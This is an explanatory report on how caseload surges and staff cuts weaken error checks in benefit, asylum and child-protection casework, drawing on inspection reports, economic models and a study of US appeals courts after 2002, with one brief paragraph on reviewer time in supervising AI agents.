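# How Caseload Surges and Staffing Cuts Weaken Safety Checks in Public Administration, and What This Suggests for Human Oversight of AI Agents

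## What safety checks in casework are and how their quality is measured

Benefit offices, immigration authorities and child protection agencies decide large numbers of individual cases. A caseworker collects facts about a person or family and applies the rules to decide whether a payment goes out, whether someone may stay in the country or whether a child stays at home. Mistakes can leave a family without income, return a refugee to persecution or leave a child with a violent parent. Agencies therefore build in safety checks, which are steps meant to catch harmful errors in a case. A first-line check is the examination a caseworker makes before deciding, such as an interview, a home visit or a review of pay slips or identity papers. A second-line check is a later review of the decision by a supervisor, an auditor working from a sample or a judge hearing an appeal.

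All of these checks take staff time, which runs short in a surge, when cases arrive faster than an agency can add staff. Cases still waiting for a decision then pile up as a backlog.

### A benefit claim, an asylum claim and a report of child abuse

In the United States, a worker who loses a job claims unemployment insurance from a state agency. The agency checks whether the claimant earned enough in an earlier qualifying period and how the job ended. Each week after that, the claimant certifies that they are able to work, available for work and looking for it, and reports any earnings. Eligibility is reassessed each week, and the U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement State Data Summary* notes that each week also brings a new chance of an improper payment. A payment is improper if it is in the wrong amount, goes to the wrong person or lacks the required evidence, whether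 or not anyone cheated. The first-line checks have to prevent such payments and also make sure that people with valid claims get their benefits.

A claimant who is turned down can appeal, but another second-line check does not depend on a complaint. Every week the state draws a random sample of paid and denied claims, and independent investigators question the claimant, the former employer and third parties such as labour unions to determine what the right decision would have been. Investigators completed 17,232 audits of payments in the nine months to March 2020. They had up to 120 days after the end of each quarter to finish.

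The British asylum route has more stages. *An inspection of asylum casework* (2021) describes them. It is a report by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration (ICIBI), a statutory watchdog over the Home Office, the ministry that decides asylum claims. A screening interview records who the claimant is, their family and their immigration history. An adult then has 20 days to return a questionnaire about the basis of the claim. The substantive interview is the claimant's main opportunity to explain why return would be dangerous. A caseworker then decides whether the claimant has shown a need for protection "to a reasonable degree of likelihood", a standard well below the balance of probabilities. The substantive interview and the weighing of evidence are the first-line checks. They are meant to prevent refugees from being sent back to persecution, the gravest harm, and to keep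 refugee status from people with no claim to it.

Several second-line checks come on top. In what the Home Office calls a "second pair of eyes", a senior colleague reads the interview or the draft decision before the letter goes out. In 2021 this was compulsory for 14 kinds of case, among them refusals of unaccompanied children and everything a newly hired caseworker produced. Senior staff also scored a random sample of decisions, with a target of 3.5%, and a central team sampled cases again, including some that the scorers had already marked. Finally, most refused claimants could appeal to a tribunal. (The Home Office's own papers call the senior colleagues' checks "first line" and the central team's "second line". Both look again at a caseworker's work, so both are second-line checks in the sense defined above.)

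A check does little for the claimant once the decision letter has arrived, though it may still teach the caseworker something. Between January and March 2020, 53% of the sampled decisions were scored after the claimant had the letter, and a senior caseworker told the inspectors that staff generally did not reverse even the worst-scoring decisions by then.

Most reports of child abuse come from teachers, doctors and others whom state law requires to report it. According to the Children's Bureau's *How the Child Welfare System Works* (2020), an agency worker first screens each report in or out, depending on whether it contains enough information and meets the state's legal definition of abuse or neglect. A caseworker then responds to the screened-in reports within a few hours to a few days. The Wisconsin Department of Children and Families' *Wisconsin's Child Welfare Process Explained*, for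 instance, gives deadlines of 24 hours or five business days. The caseworker may speak with the parents, the child, teachers and doctors, and then records whether the evidence supports the allegation. If it does, the report is substantiated. Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), a commentary on the federal figures, reports that agencies received 4.365 million referrals in fiscal year 2024, screened in 47.1% of them and found 532,228 children to be victims. Mistakes in this process can lead to further injury to a child or the needless break-up of a family.

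Second-line checks in child protection are uneven. *Introduction to NC Child Welfare System* (DePasquale, 2025) lists a two-level review at the screening stage in North Carolina. If the agency wants to remove a child or compel the parents to accept services, a juvenile court hears the evidence, and for a child in foster care federal law requires a further hearing at least every 12 months. But the court sees only the cases that the agency brings to it, so a report that the agency screens out or closes as unfounded ordinarily reaches no judge.

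### Wrongful approval and wrongful refusal

A check can fail in two ways. A wrongful approval lets through something the agency should have stopped, such as an ineligible claim or a home too dangerous for the child in it. A wrongful refusal stops something that should have gone through, such as a valid claim.

Agencies usually hear more about wrongful refusals than wrongful grants. People who are wrongly refused know that something has gone wrong and can often appeal to a tribunal, whereas nobody appeals against receiving refugee status on thin evidence. Agencies can find wrongful grants by reviewing files, as the Home Office's Chief Casework Team did in August and September 2025. The team re-read 47 of 348 grants and judged that 37 of them lacked enough evidence for a decision, according to *An inspection of asylum casework* by the present Chief Inspector, Tuckett (2026). He calls it a limited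 exercise, and 47 files are few.

Where public money is involved, by contrast, official statistics give more weight to wrong payments than to wrong denials. In SNAP, the US food assistance programme, the federal government judges states by a payment error rate. *What to Know About the SNAP PER* (2026), from APHSA, the association of state human services agencies, lists application denials among the things this rate does not measure. States do sample denials, but under the Code of Federal Regulations' *7 CFR Part 275 Subpart C* (2023) these "negative" cases are sampled separately from the active cases used to calculate the payment error rate. The unemployment audit likewise estimates what share of denials were wrong but puts no dollar figure on them. The headline figures therefore include overpayments but mostly leave out households that are wrongly denied and do not appeal.

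In child protection, parents who lose a child to foster care get a hearing, but a young child left in a dangerous home cannot file an appeal. The agency therefore learns of a wrongful approval late, through a new report, an injury or a death, and the case may then become national news.

### Minutes per case

A surge in cases leaves less time to check each one. An office with 20 caseworkers on 35 hours a week has 700 hours, or 42,000 minutes. If 1,000 cases come in each week, caseworkers have an average of 42 minutes per case to read the file, phone the employer, check the documents and write the decision. If intake then rises by 40% and two caseworkers leave, the office has 37,800 minutes for 1,400 cases, or 27 minutes each. Together, the higher intake and the loss of a tenth of the staff cut the time per case by more than a third.

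There are four ways out, and an office can mix them.

The office can keep spending 42 minutes on each case and let the queue grow. It then decides 900 cases a week and leaves 500 undecided, so after ten weeks 5,000 people are waiting. In the British asylum system, new claims outnumbered decisions in every year from 2014 to 2020, and ICIBI put the backlog at the end of 2020 at 51,321 claimants, about double the figure two years earlier. The checks may survive intact, but the delay does harm, for example when a child in danger waits ten weeks for a visit.

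An agency can keep its queue from growing by spending 27 minutes on every case. The first-line check then shrinks, in ways that depend largely on caseworkers' coping habits.

The office can check some cases properly and process the rest without checks. If an unchecked case takes 10 minutes, it has time to spend the full 42 minutes on about 740 of its 1,400 cases, or 53%. Second-line checks are even easier to cut, because no claimant is waiting for them. The US unemployment audit stopped from April to June 2020, when the federal government relaxed its requirements on states because of the pandemic. States paid out $64.36 billion that quarter, compared with $20.45 billion in the previous nine months. The Home Office has since lowered its sampling target for asylum decisions from 3.5% to 2%, though it also began sampling interviews at 2%. In April 2023 it stopped the "second pair of eyes" check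 for claims it certifies as bound to fail (Asylum Information Database, *Number of staff and nature of the first instance authority*, 2026). Two years earlier, people with such claims could appeal only after leaving the country, so a check before the decision letter went out mattered most to them.

The office could instead hire more caseworkers. To give 1,400 cases 42 minutes each, it needs 28, ten more than it has, and the quick way to fill ten posts is to lower the entry requirements. New staff also take up experienced colleagues' time. At the Home Office, senior colleagues had to check all of a new caseworker's work until sign-off, and one senior manager guessed in the 2021 inspection that 30 to 40% of cases were getting a second reading as a result. In its quality reports, the department gave the same burden as the reason some units fell short on routine sampling. Lower entry standards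 can therefore shorten the queue while reducing second-line checks just as more errors come through.

For people who supervise AI agents (AI systems that carry out a task over many steps and act on files, software or records themselves), the time available per item is likewise the reviewers' hours divided by the number of agent actions they review. A company can start more agents in minutes but cannot train more reviewers that quickly, so the time per item falls unless the company reviews a smaller share of the actions.

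### How agencies measure the quality of checks

Review quality is how often a check finds errors and leaves correct decisions alone. An agency could measure it directly only if it already knew the right answer in every case, which would make the check unnecessary, so agencies use indirect measures.

A quality sample is the most direct of these. The Home Office scores sampled asylum decisions and interviews from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 means only minor errors, 3 means at least one significant error, 4 means an error serious enough to fail the work although the outcome is probably correct, and 5 means that the outcome is probably wrong or that the error touches a matter such as safeguarding or security. The target is for 75% of the sample to score 1 or 2. The scores are only as reliable as the people who give them. In 2021 caseworkers complained that one specialist would approve a decision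 and another would call it wrong. Tuckett's asylum inspection found that 54% of decisions scored 1 or 2 in the year to October 2025, but the Home Office's own analysis put the figure at 62%, and nobody could reconcile the two. Senior caseworkers check the specialists' work in turn, and they found it satisfactory in only 38% of their checks on decisions.

Benefit programmes rely on payment error rates. According to *SNAP Quality Control*, from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), states review about 50,000 SNAP cases a year and USDA reviews about half of those again. FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger organisation, points out that reviewers spend substantially more time on each case than frontline staff do and often use data that frontline staff do not have. The rate in effect compares a hurried decision with an unhurried one, which makes it useful to watch in a surge.

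The weakness of this measure is that states help produce the error rate by which the federal government judges them. Between 2004 and 2015 the government paid states more than $220 million in bonuses for accuracy and imposed almost $27 million in penalties. In 2015 the USDA Office of Inspector General audited eight states and found that in all of them, private consultants or error review committees had worked to explain away errors that reviewers had found and the states should have reported. Officials at the food programme objected that the auditors had not looked into other causes for the falling rates. The auditors answered that the steep drops had generally come only after a state hired a consultant. This suggests that consultants contributed to the drops, but eight states without a comparison group are not enough to establish this. The rate can also be distorted without anyone acting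 in bad faith. In January 2012 the programme raised the threshold below which it ignores errors from $25 to $50, so a $40 mistake that had counted in December no longer counted, and the rate could fall without caseworkers becoming more careful.

Where people can appeal, agencies also track the reversal rate, the share of reviewed decisions that a higher body overturns. The Home Office aimed to win 60 to 65% of its asylum appeals, but between July 2019 and December 2020 it won 51 to 58% each quarter. Some of the losses were not due to bad casework, since a claimant may bring new evidence or conditions in the home country may change.

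The harder problem is what a change in the rate means. Leave aside correct decisions that reviewers overturn by mistake, and the reversal rate is a product:

reversal rate = (share of challenged decisions that are wrong) × (share of the wrong ones that reviewers catch)

Suppose 30% of challenged refusals are wrong and reviewers catch 80% of those. The reversal rate is 24%. If better training halves the errors to 15%, the rate falls to 12%. If instead the errors stay at 30% and overworked reviewers catch only 40% of them, the rate also falls to 12%. A manager who sees only the reversal rate cannot tell these two cases apart, and may mistake weaker review for better casework.

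Reversal rates also depend on people's willingness to complain. *An inspection of Administrative Reviews* (Tuckett, 2026) examines the internal procedure that replaced many British immigration appeals. Applicants usually pay £80, and the government warns that an answer can take 12 months or more. The foreword gives the view of Tuckett's predecessor, David Bolt, that reversal rates indicate decision quality only to the extent that the reviews are sound and applicants regard them as an effective remedy. If people with good cases give up on the procedure, a smaller share of the challenged decisions will be wrong, and the reversal rate will fall even though the quality of decisions has not changed.

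For child protection, the usual outcome measure is recurrence of harm. The Administration for Children and Families' *Outcomes 1 and 2* publishes the share of child victims who suffer maltreatment again within 12 months. This measure comes closest to the purpose of the checks. But a child counts as a victim only if the agency's response to a report ends in a qualifying finding, so an agency that confirms fewer reports will tend to record less recurrence, regardless of what is happening in the homes. Finkelhor and Saito (2026), in *Updated Trends in Child Maltreatment, 2024*, note that reports to agencies have risen overall while the cases confirmed after investigation have declined. Child Welfare Monitor argues that changes in state policy and practice affect the recorded declines too much for them to be read as real trends in maltreatment.

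Because each of these numbers reflects both the quality of the decisions and the quality of the checking, researchers look for situations in which only one of the two has changed. They can find these in natural experiments, where an outside event changes conditions for some people or offices but not for others, and the two groups can be compared. For example, a ministry might halve the time its appeal reviewers have in one region but not in another, while caseworkers in both regions work as before. If reversals then drop only in the first region, the cause is probably hurried review rather than better first decisions. This inference holds as long as reversals in the two regions would otherwise have followed the same trend and the change did not affect who appeals.

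## How caseworkers cope with too many cases: theory and surveys

When a surge cuts the time per case from 42 minutes to 27, the rules seldom specify which 15 minutes of work a caseworker should leave out. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, the political scientist Lipsky (1980) argued that the routines workers invent to get through the day become, in effect, the agency's policy. His theory covers welfare workers, police officers, teachers, lower-court judges and others who deal with the public in person and have wide discretion over what each person gets.

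### Rationing time, picking clients, sorting them into types

Lipsky argues that demand for a free public service tends to rise until it meets the supply. He compares it to the Long Island Expressway, where engineers added lanes and more drivers came until the jams returned. If he is right, front-line staff nearly always have more work than they can do well, and a surge makes this worse.

Overloaded staff ration services, usually without openly refusing anyone. One New York welfare office shut its doors at noon because it already had as many Medicaid applicants as its workers could process in an eight-hour day. Seven of the city's welfare centres examined claims more closely and demanded more documents, which cut their acceptance rates for new cases by 17%. In Boston, housing inspectors had to make more than one attempt to reach a tenant who complained, a rule meant to guarantee an inspection.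 Some learned to telephone when the tenant was likely to be out, and after three failed visits they could close the case without inspecting.

Workers also pick the clients who will make their figures look good, which Lipsky calls creaming. His example comes from the sociologist Peter Blau's study of an employment agency. When the agency began judging counsellors by how many people they placed in jobs, they focused on those who were easiest to place and neglected the rest. In a passage quoted by the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, Lipsky likens creaming to battlefield triage. The comparison is generous, because triage is meant to save the most lives rather than to meet a target.

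Simplification is the habit that matters most for first-line checks. Lipsky reports a study of two legal aid offices where lawyers ran interviews from a standard form. Interviews averaged 35 minutes, in which the lawyer interrupted the client 10.4 times on average and the client interrupted the lawyer 3.8 times. Lawyers who ask only for the facts they expect will mostly find the kinds of case they expect. This saves time on ordinary cases but fails on unusual ones, which are often what an asylum interview or a home visit is meant to find. Some simplifications become stereotypes. Lipsky attributes the need for them to the workload and says their content may reflect wider social prejudices, so he thinks retraining staff without changing the work will not remove them.

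Officials who do second-line checks have their own shortcut, rubber-stamping, in which they accept someone else's judgment to avoid making their own, so the file shows two signatures even though only one person has thought about the case.

Lipsky's evidence consists of illustrations, most of them from American cities in the 1960s and 1970s. He does not measure how any one office's decisions change as its caseload rises. He also doubts that small changes in caseload matter much. Hiring a tenth more teachers, for example, would still leave a teacher managing about 27 children instead of 30. The theory is therefore hard to refute with a study of modest caseload changes, because finding no effect would also fit it.

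The theory also does not settle whether errors mostly keep eligible people out or let ineligible people in. The New York examples are all of people kept out. Lipsky later used the term "bureaucratic disentitlement" for the process by which people lose benefits through low-level practice while the law stays the same. *Addressing Bureaucratic Disentitlement* (Blasi 1988) describes it as a more insidious form of retrenchment than the open restrictions on eligibility that accompanied the budget cuts of the 1980s. Two arguments from economics are more informative about the direction of errors.

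### When output counts and care does not

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked why so many employers pay a fixed wage even when they could measure and reward output. Their answer concerns jobs with several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. In their main case, a worker cares how much total effort the job takes but not how that effort is divided, so any reward for the measurable part draws attention away from the others. For example, critics of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores expected it to crowd out curiosity, creative thinking and skill in writing and speaking. The harder it is to measure the neglected part, the weaker the reward for the measured part should be, and in some jobs there should be no reward for it at all.

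The same logic applies to a benefit office. Suppose a caseworker has 2,100 minutes a week and one claim in ten is ineligible. If she spends 42 minutes on each claim, she decides 50 a week, catches 90% of the ineligible ones and wrongly approves 0.5 on average. If she spends 30 minutes, she decides 70 but catches only 60%, and wrongly approves 2.8. On a fixed salary she has no reason to spend less than the 42 minutes her manager asks for, but if the manager offers £3 per decision, she earns £60 more a week by hurrying. If each extra decision is worth £40 to the agency and each wrongful approval costs it £500, the 20 extra decisions are worth £800 and the extra errors cost £1,150. The agency is worse off even before it pays the bonus, although its output figures improve by 40%. A manager who also counted the ineligible claims caught would notice little, because that number falls only from 4.5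 to 4.2 a week.

One remedy in the paper is to divide the work, so that one employee does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest. This supports giving second-line checks to people who have no output target. The division fails if the agency also starts counting the checkers' output.

Few agencies pay caseworkers per decision, so the argument depends on some other reward, such as passing probation or avoiding a reprimand for missing an output target. In examples Lipsky gives, that kind of pressure was enough to change how people worked. Police forces lowered their serious crime figures by recording burglaries as larcenies, and housing inspectors raised their productivity by visiting more premises and inspecting each less carefully.

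Performance targets may still matter less than the number of cases. In *Performance Management, Caseloads and the Frontline Provision of Social Services*, Berkel and Knies (2016) studied front-line workers in 14 Dutch welfare agencies who were helping benefit recipients into work. High caseloads harmed the workers' performance, while performance management had a more modest effect. An overloaded office that dropped its targets would therefore probably recover only part of the lost care.

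### Oversight that waits for complaints

Managers cannot re-examine every case, so they tend to check the ones that draw complaints. Prendergast (2003), in *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency*, models how this affects an official who decides whether a claimant gets a benefit. She gathers evidence that points to the right decision with probability *q*, which is at least one half. The claimant knows whether he is eligible but wants the benefit either way, so he complains only if he is wrongly refused. The agency investigates a share of complaints and a share of approvals, and penalises the official if it finds she was wrong.

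Now take a case in which her evidence says "refuse". If she refuses, she runs a risk only when the evidence is misleading, and then she faces a complaint. If she approves against the evidence, she is probably wrong, but no one will draw attention to it. She will refuse honestly only if

(1 − *q*) × (share of complaints investigated) ≤ *q* × (share of uncontested approvals investigated)

Suppose a caseworker has evidence for refusing a claim that is right 80% of the time. Her agency investigates every complaint and checks a 2% sample of approvals, the Home Office's current target for asylum decisions. If she refuses, she has a 20% risk of a penalty. If she approves, the risk is only 1.6%, because the approval has an 80% chance of being wrong but a 2% chance of being checked. To make refusal the safer choice, the agency would have to check more than a quarter of approvals or investigate fewer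 than 8% of complaints.

A surge tightens this constraint. If a rushed caseworker's evidence is right only 65% of the time, the risk from an honest refusal rises to 35% and the risk from a dishonest approval falls to 1.3%. The agency would then have to sample more than half of all approvals when it has the fewest people to do so.

Prendergast's official therefore leans towards giving people what they ask for. The agency compensates by ignoring some justified complaints, checking approvals more than their error rate alone would warrant, and letting decisions take longer so that officials can be surer of them. Overall, it refuses requests more often than it would if it could trust officials to refuse honestly. The model therefore predicts that officials will be lenient only where the agency has not adjusted, as may happen early in a surge.

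He cites the Los Angeles police, who began investigating all complaints more seriously in 1998. Over the next few years the department suspended or dismissed more than a tenth of its officers, compared with fewer than one in 2,000 a year before. Narcotics arrests had fallen by roughly half by 2001. The timing fits his argument, though a before-and-after comparison in one city cannot exclude other causes.

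The argument depends on two conditions that do not hold everywhere. First, the official must have something to lose from an investigation. A caseworker whose lost appeals never affect her has no reason to avoid them. Second, the people harmed by a wrongful approval must be unaware of it or unorganised. This is true of taxpayers when someone receives unemployment benefit by mistake, but a crime victim can complain when the police fail to make an arrest. A companion paper, *Consumers and Agency Problems* (Prendergast, 2002), showed that complaints are simply useful where claimants and the agency want the same outcome.

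### The least-work hypothesis

Together, the three accounts suggest the hypothesis that overloaded reviewers drift towards the outcome that takes the least work and is least likely to be challenged. Lipsky explains why reviewers need to save time, Holmstrom and Milgrom explain why they save it by taking less care, and Prendergast explains which errors will stay hidden. The direction of drift depends on the procedure, so it differs between kinds of check.

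| Check | Least work | Who might challenge that outcome | Expected effect of overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit claim that the agency pays unless it finds a problem | Approve on the claimant's word | Almost nobody | More wrongful approvals and overpayments |
| Benefit claim that the claimant must document in full | Refuse because a paper is missing | The claimant, if able to appeal | More wrongful refusals on procedural grounds |
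| Asylum claim | Usually grant, because a refusal needs reasons that can survive a tribunal | Almost nobody | Fewer refusals, and more grants on thin evidence |
| Appeal | Uphold the decision | The claimant, in a higher court | A lower reversal rate and more cases in the higher court |
| Report of child abuse | Screen out the report or close it as unfounded | Rarely anyone, since the child cannot | Fewer confirmed reports, and more later harm in closed cases |

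The two halves of the hypothesis can predict different decisions. On appeal, upholding a refusal takes less work because the reviewer can adopt reasons that someone else has written. But the disappointed claimant may then go to court, whereas overturning the refusal may end the matter. The prediction in the table assumes that saving effort matters more to the reviewer, which is likelier if the courts above defer to the reviewer.

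The prediction is also uncertain for asylum. A caseworker who can paste standard paragraphs into a refusal letter, and who never hears how the appeal went, may find refusing as quick as granting. Overload would then lead to more reversals on appeal, with no rise in grants. Refusing also takes little effort when a claimant has missed a deadline or has no right to appeal before removal.

For abuse reports, the decision more likely to be challenged can change suddenly. After a publicised death in a case that the agency had closed, a caseworker may feel safer removing a child than leaving one at home, although removal means more work.

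The hypothesis would be wrong if tired and hurried people simply made more mistakes of every kind, because wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals would then rise together. The hypothesis would gain support if the errors that the procedure makes easy rose more than the others.

### Why quality might hold up

Lipsky's own book gives some support to a more hopeful view of the same offices. He writes that most front-line workers remain reasonably dedicated to the aims of their occupation. Many entered public service to help people, and they meet the people affected every day. A professional who will not sign off a case without seeing the child may let the paperwork slide or work late before she gives up the visit. Lipsky says that, at their best, workers find fair ways of handling people in bulk.

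Triage can also let an office catch many of the errors it would otherwise miss during a surge, if it sorts cases well. The office in the earlier example has 1,400 cases a week and time to fully check 740 of them. Suppose 140 cases contain an error and a full check finds 90% of errors, so checking every case would catch 126. If the office picks its 740 cases at random, it catches about 67. If it can identify, from a quick look, 560 risky cases that hold 80% of the errors, it can check all of those and 180 of the others, and it catches about 106. The result depends on whether the office sorts by risk of error or, as Blau's counsellors did, by ease of handling. Berkel and Knies found some support for triage. Workers who concentrated on part of their caseload somewhat reduced the harm from high numbers but did not remove it.

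Spare capacity also helps offices absorb a surge. Police forces and emergency rooms plan for it because everyone accepts that they must cope with peaks. Welfare offices officially have none, and Lipsky notes that excessive caseloads there do not count as a malfunction. But workers create their own reserve. Police officers, for example, delay reporting that they have finished a call until they have caught up on paperwork, and dispatchers tacitly let them. Staff have good reason to hide this time because a manager who discovers it will fill it with more cases. A moderate surge may therefore use up hidden slack without making decisions worse.

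If this view is right, quality should stay level as caseloads rise until staff have no slack left, then drop, starting with the cases they judged least urgent. Under the least-work hypothesis, by contrast, even a moderate surge should bias decisions.

### What caseworkers report

Surveys show whether officials feel the pressure that these theories assume. In southern Sweden, researchers asked 473 officials to describe in their own words the main barriers to making decisions of the highest quality. The group included 166 staff of the Tax Agency, 104 of the Social Insurance Agency and 203 police investigators. The researchers classified the first barrier that each person named.

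Limited time was the most common answer overall, at 15.9% of all responses, and another 11.0% named workload. At the Social Insurance Agency, which decides on sickness benefits, 26.9% named workload and 17.3% limited time, so more than two in five put the pressure of work first. Police investigators more often blamed poor case documents (15.8%) or other people involved in the case, such as prosecutors (14.8%), and only 8.9% named limited time. When asked separately what made it hard to plan their work, 37.6% of all respondents and 55.2% of the police named interruptions. Time pressure thus seems to matter most at the benefit agency, while the police depend more on what others send them.

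*Caseload and Workload Considerations in Public Child Welfare* (Lawrence, Leake and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of 2,157 child protection caseworkers in three American states. The average worker had 17.16 families, although the Child Welfare League of America recommends no more than 12. The survey found that 72.4% of workers exceeded that limit and 15.7% had between 24 and 50 families.

Caseload correlated only weakly with how rushed people felt. The correlation was 0.20, so differences in caseload account for about 4% of the differences in reported time pressure. Experienced staff reported high pressure whatever their caseload, while newer staff reported more pressure when they had more families. Lawrence and colleagues had expected experience to protect people, and they concluded that capping caseloads would not be enough by itself. The number of families is also a crude measure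 of work, since one family may need a single phone call and another a week in court. The weak correlation therefore does not show that time per case is unimportant, but it is a reason not to use caseload as a stand-in for it.

Neither survey measured actual decisions. The wording of the Swedish question presupposed barriers, so the answers could be used to rank them but not to identify an office that had none. Participation was voluntary, and a little over half of the invited police investigators replied. The Social Insurance Agency's sample came from staff who had already offered to take part. The Tax Agency distributed its own forms, so no one can calculate its response rate. Officials may also prefer to blame their workload for mistakes that have other causes.

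Staff surveys could also understate how much shortcuts harm decisions. Lipsky points out that people who cannot bear the gap between what the job demands and what they can deliver tend to leave, and a staff survey misses them. Those who stay often come to see their shortcuts as the proper way to do the job, and a caseworker who sees nothing wrong with a shortcut will not list it as a threat to the quality of her decisions.

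## A natural experiment: US immigration appeals and the courts after 2002

In 2002 the United States sped up its internal review of deportation orders, and much of the resulting work went to federal courts that had no say in the change. Caseloads rose sharply in two of those courts but barely changed in the others, which made it possible to compare them.

Immigration judges, who work for the Justice Department rather than the judiciary, decide whether someone must leave the country. A person who loses can appeal to the Board of Immigration Appeals, part of the same department, and then to a federal court of appeals. Both reviews are second-line checks. The courts of appeals are organised in regional circuits and also hear civil and criminal appeals from the federal trial courts, called district courts. They receive roughly 60,000 appeals a year and must act on every one. Their decisions are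 nearly always final, because the Supreme Court takes only about eighty cases a year.

### How the Board cleared its backlog

In February 2002 Attorney General John Ashcroft promised to clear about 56,000 cases waiting at the Board. In March the Board's chair extended a "streamlined" procedure to all asylum and deportation appeals. One member, instead of the usual three, now normally decided each appeal and could affirm the immigration judge's order without writing an opinion. *Lightened Scrutiny* (Huang 2011) reports that output doubled almost at once, more of the decisions upheld deportation, and over half were summary orders that gave no reasons.

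This fits the least-work hypothesis, but it is weak evidence about the Board. The new procedure covered all asylum and deportation appeals at once, so there was no unaffected group to compare them with, and the appeals in the backlog may have been weaker than usual.

The effect on the courts is much clearer. Palmer (2006), a staff attorney at the Second Circuit, the court of appeals for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, describes it in *The Second Circuit's "New Asylum Seekers"*. Nationally, petitions against Board decisions rose from about 150 a month to about 770. The Second Circuit received 7,723 between April 2002 and October 2005, compared with 2,360 in the previous thirty years. Its total docket grew by 56% between fiscal years 2001 and 2005, and Palmer calculates that it would have grown by only 3% if immigration petitions had stayed level. The court had thirteen judgeships throughout.

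The Board was issuing more decisions, and the people who lost were also more likely to petition the federal courts. Palmer suggests several possible reasons for the higher petition rate, including dissatisfaction with the Board's new procedures. With unexplained orders, federal judges also increasingly had to review an immigration judge's oral ruling directly, because the Board had not first fixed its minor flaws.

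The Second Circuit sent immigration cases to compulsory mediation, shortened filing deadlines, set up a specialist staff unit and, in October 2005, began deciding asylum appeals without oral argument. By mid-2006 it was deciding immigration appeals faster than they arrived. Huang's study ends just before the October 2005 change, so it covers the years when the pressure was greatest and the main relief had not yet begun.

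### Why Huang counted civil appeals

American judges had long suspected that heavy caseloads made appeal courts more deferential, meaning more willing to let a trial judge's ruling stand. Judge John Gibbons pointed to reversal rates that had declined for years while caseloads grew. Judge Richard Posner shared this suspicion in the 1990s, but wrote in 2006 that the courts had absorbed the growth fairly painlessly and that he had no impression that quality had fallen.

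A long-term fall in reversal rates doesn't by itself show that judges are reviewing cases less carefully, because the rate also falls when weak appeals multiply faster than strong ones. The immigration petitions had the same problem. The Board decisions reaching the courts were now of a different kind, so a change in how often the courts overturned them could have come from the decisions or from the judges.

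Huang therefore left out the immigration cases and studied civil appeals, such as disputes over contracts, injuries, job discrimination and copyright. The Board's work could not affect the quality of the district court rulings in these cases. Immigration petitions also go straight from the Board to the court of appeals, so the surge could not have rushed the district judges. The only plausible link between the two groups of cases was that the same appeals court heard both.

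About three-quarters of the people whose cases made up the surge had first appeared before an immigration judge in the Second Circuit or the Ninth, which covers California and other western states. The surge increased the total number of cases reaching each of these courts by more than 40%. Huang compared the change in these two courts with the change in the other nine numbered circuits over the same period, assuming that all eleven would have followed parallel trends without the surge. His main data run from late 1997 to the third quarter of 2005. He excluded criminal appeals and prisoners' suits because new statutes and Supreme Court rulings had disrupted both. He defined a reversal as any decision that undid at least part of the trial court's ruling or sent the case back.

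### Fewer reversals in the flooded courts

From 1999 to 2001, before the surge, about 10% of civil appeals in the Second Circuit and 13% in the Ninth ended in a reversal. Huang estimates that three years into the surge, the rate was about four percentage points lower in each, a relative drop of about 40% in the Second Circuit and 30% in the Ninth. The rate in the other circuits stayed roughly flat.

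Huang then narrowed the sample to rule out particular explanations. He first removed appeals by people without lawyers, which get special handling from court staff. He next removed cases involving the federal government, because the government had moved some of its lawyers onto the immigration overflow.

| Civil appeals included | Change in Second Circuit (percentage points) | Change in Ninth Circuit (percentage points) |
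|---|---|---|
| All | −3.8 | −3.9 to −4.2 |
| Every party had a lawyer | −4.8 to −5.1 | −4.5 to −4.7 |
| Every party had a lawyer and the federal government was not involved | −6.0 to −6.7 | −3.6 to −4.0 |

The ranges reflect two assumptions about how long the surge took to affect the courts, half a year or a year. Huang's estimates are also conservative, because reversal rates in the two courts had been rising before the surge. If he assumes they would have kept rising, the fall attributable to the surge exceeds five percentage points.

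Only two of the eleven courts were flooded with appeals, and with so few the usual formulas tend to understate the margin of error, so the statistical tests deserve less weight than the pattern over time. None of the other nine circuits showed the same pattern on its own, which is more reassuring than the test results.

### The vacancy crisis of 1996 to 1998

The Second Circuit had gone through a shortage of judges a few years earlier. Between 1996 and early 1998, five of its thirteen seats fell vacant while the Senate held up the president's nominees. The workload per active judge rose by about 60%, before counting help from semi-retired and visiting judges. In the spring of 1998 the chief judge declared a judicial emergency, and the Senate filled four of the seats later that year.

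Reversals in civil appeals dropped during the shortage and rebounded once the new judges arrived. Few things other than workload would push the figure down and then up again within about two years. The formal legal standards for reviewing trial rulings did not change back and forth in that time. Party politics can't easily explain the pattern either. Four of the five judges who left were Republican appointees and all the replacements were Democratic ones, so the departures and the arrivals both shifted the court toward Democratic appointees, while reversals fell and then rose.

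The neighbouring Third Circuit is a good comparison. It covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, has fourteen judgeships compared with the Second Circuit's thirteen, and received its George W. Bush appointees at about the same time. It had neither the Second Circuit's vacancies nor a comparable surge in cases, and its reversals stayed at roughly the same level.

### What else could explain the fall

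The attacks of 11 September 2001, which disrupted New York only months before the surge, probably do not explain the fall in reversals. Such a shock should have caused a sudden change followed by a recovery, but the fall grew over the following years. The Third and Fourth Circuits, which include New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Virginia, would also have felt the attacks, yet their results developed quite differently.

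A change in the civil appeals themselves is harder to rule out. Huang found no abrupt shift in the number filed, which fell gradually in both the flooded circuits and the others. A sudden change in their quality is therefore unlikely, but the court data contain too little about individual cases to rule it out. His rates are also shares of all appeals that ended, including those the parties settled or abandoned, so an increase in those could also have lowered the rates.

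The data also do not identify judges, so the study cannot show how extra work led to fewer reversals. Huang's possible explanations include more reliance on clerks and staff attorneys, less information reaching the judges, and the postponement of harder cases. Two judges he quotes describe mechanisms close to Lipsky's. Ruggero Aldisert warned that some courts affirm because a reversal needs a researched opinion that takes time to write. Patricia Wald said that too many cases fail because someone did not raise the right point in the right way at an earlier stage, and blamed time and docket pressure. Judge Jon Newman, a former chief judge of the Second Circuit, told Huang that judges were unlikely to have consciously changed their behaviour.

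Judges also faced administrative pressure to hurry. Circuit courts make each judge account to colleagues for every overdue opinion assigned to them, so judges would be embarrassed if they let the queue grow to protect their time per case. Posner warned that judges who appear to be evaluated only on speed will work faster at the expense of quality, which is Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument applied to a court.

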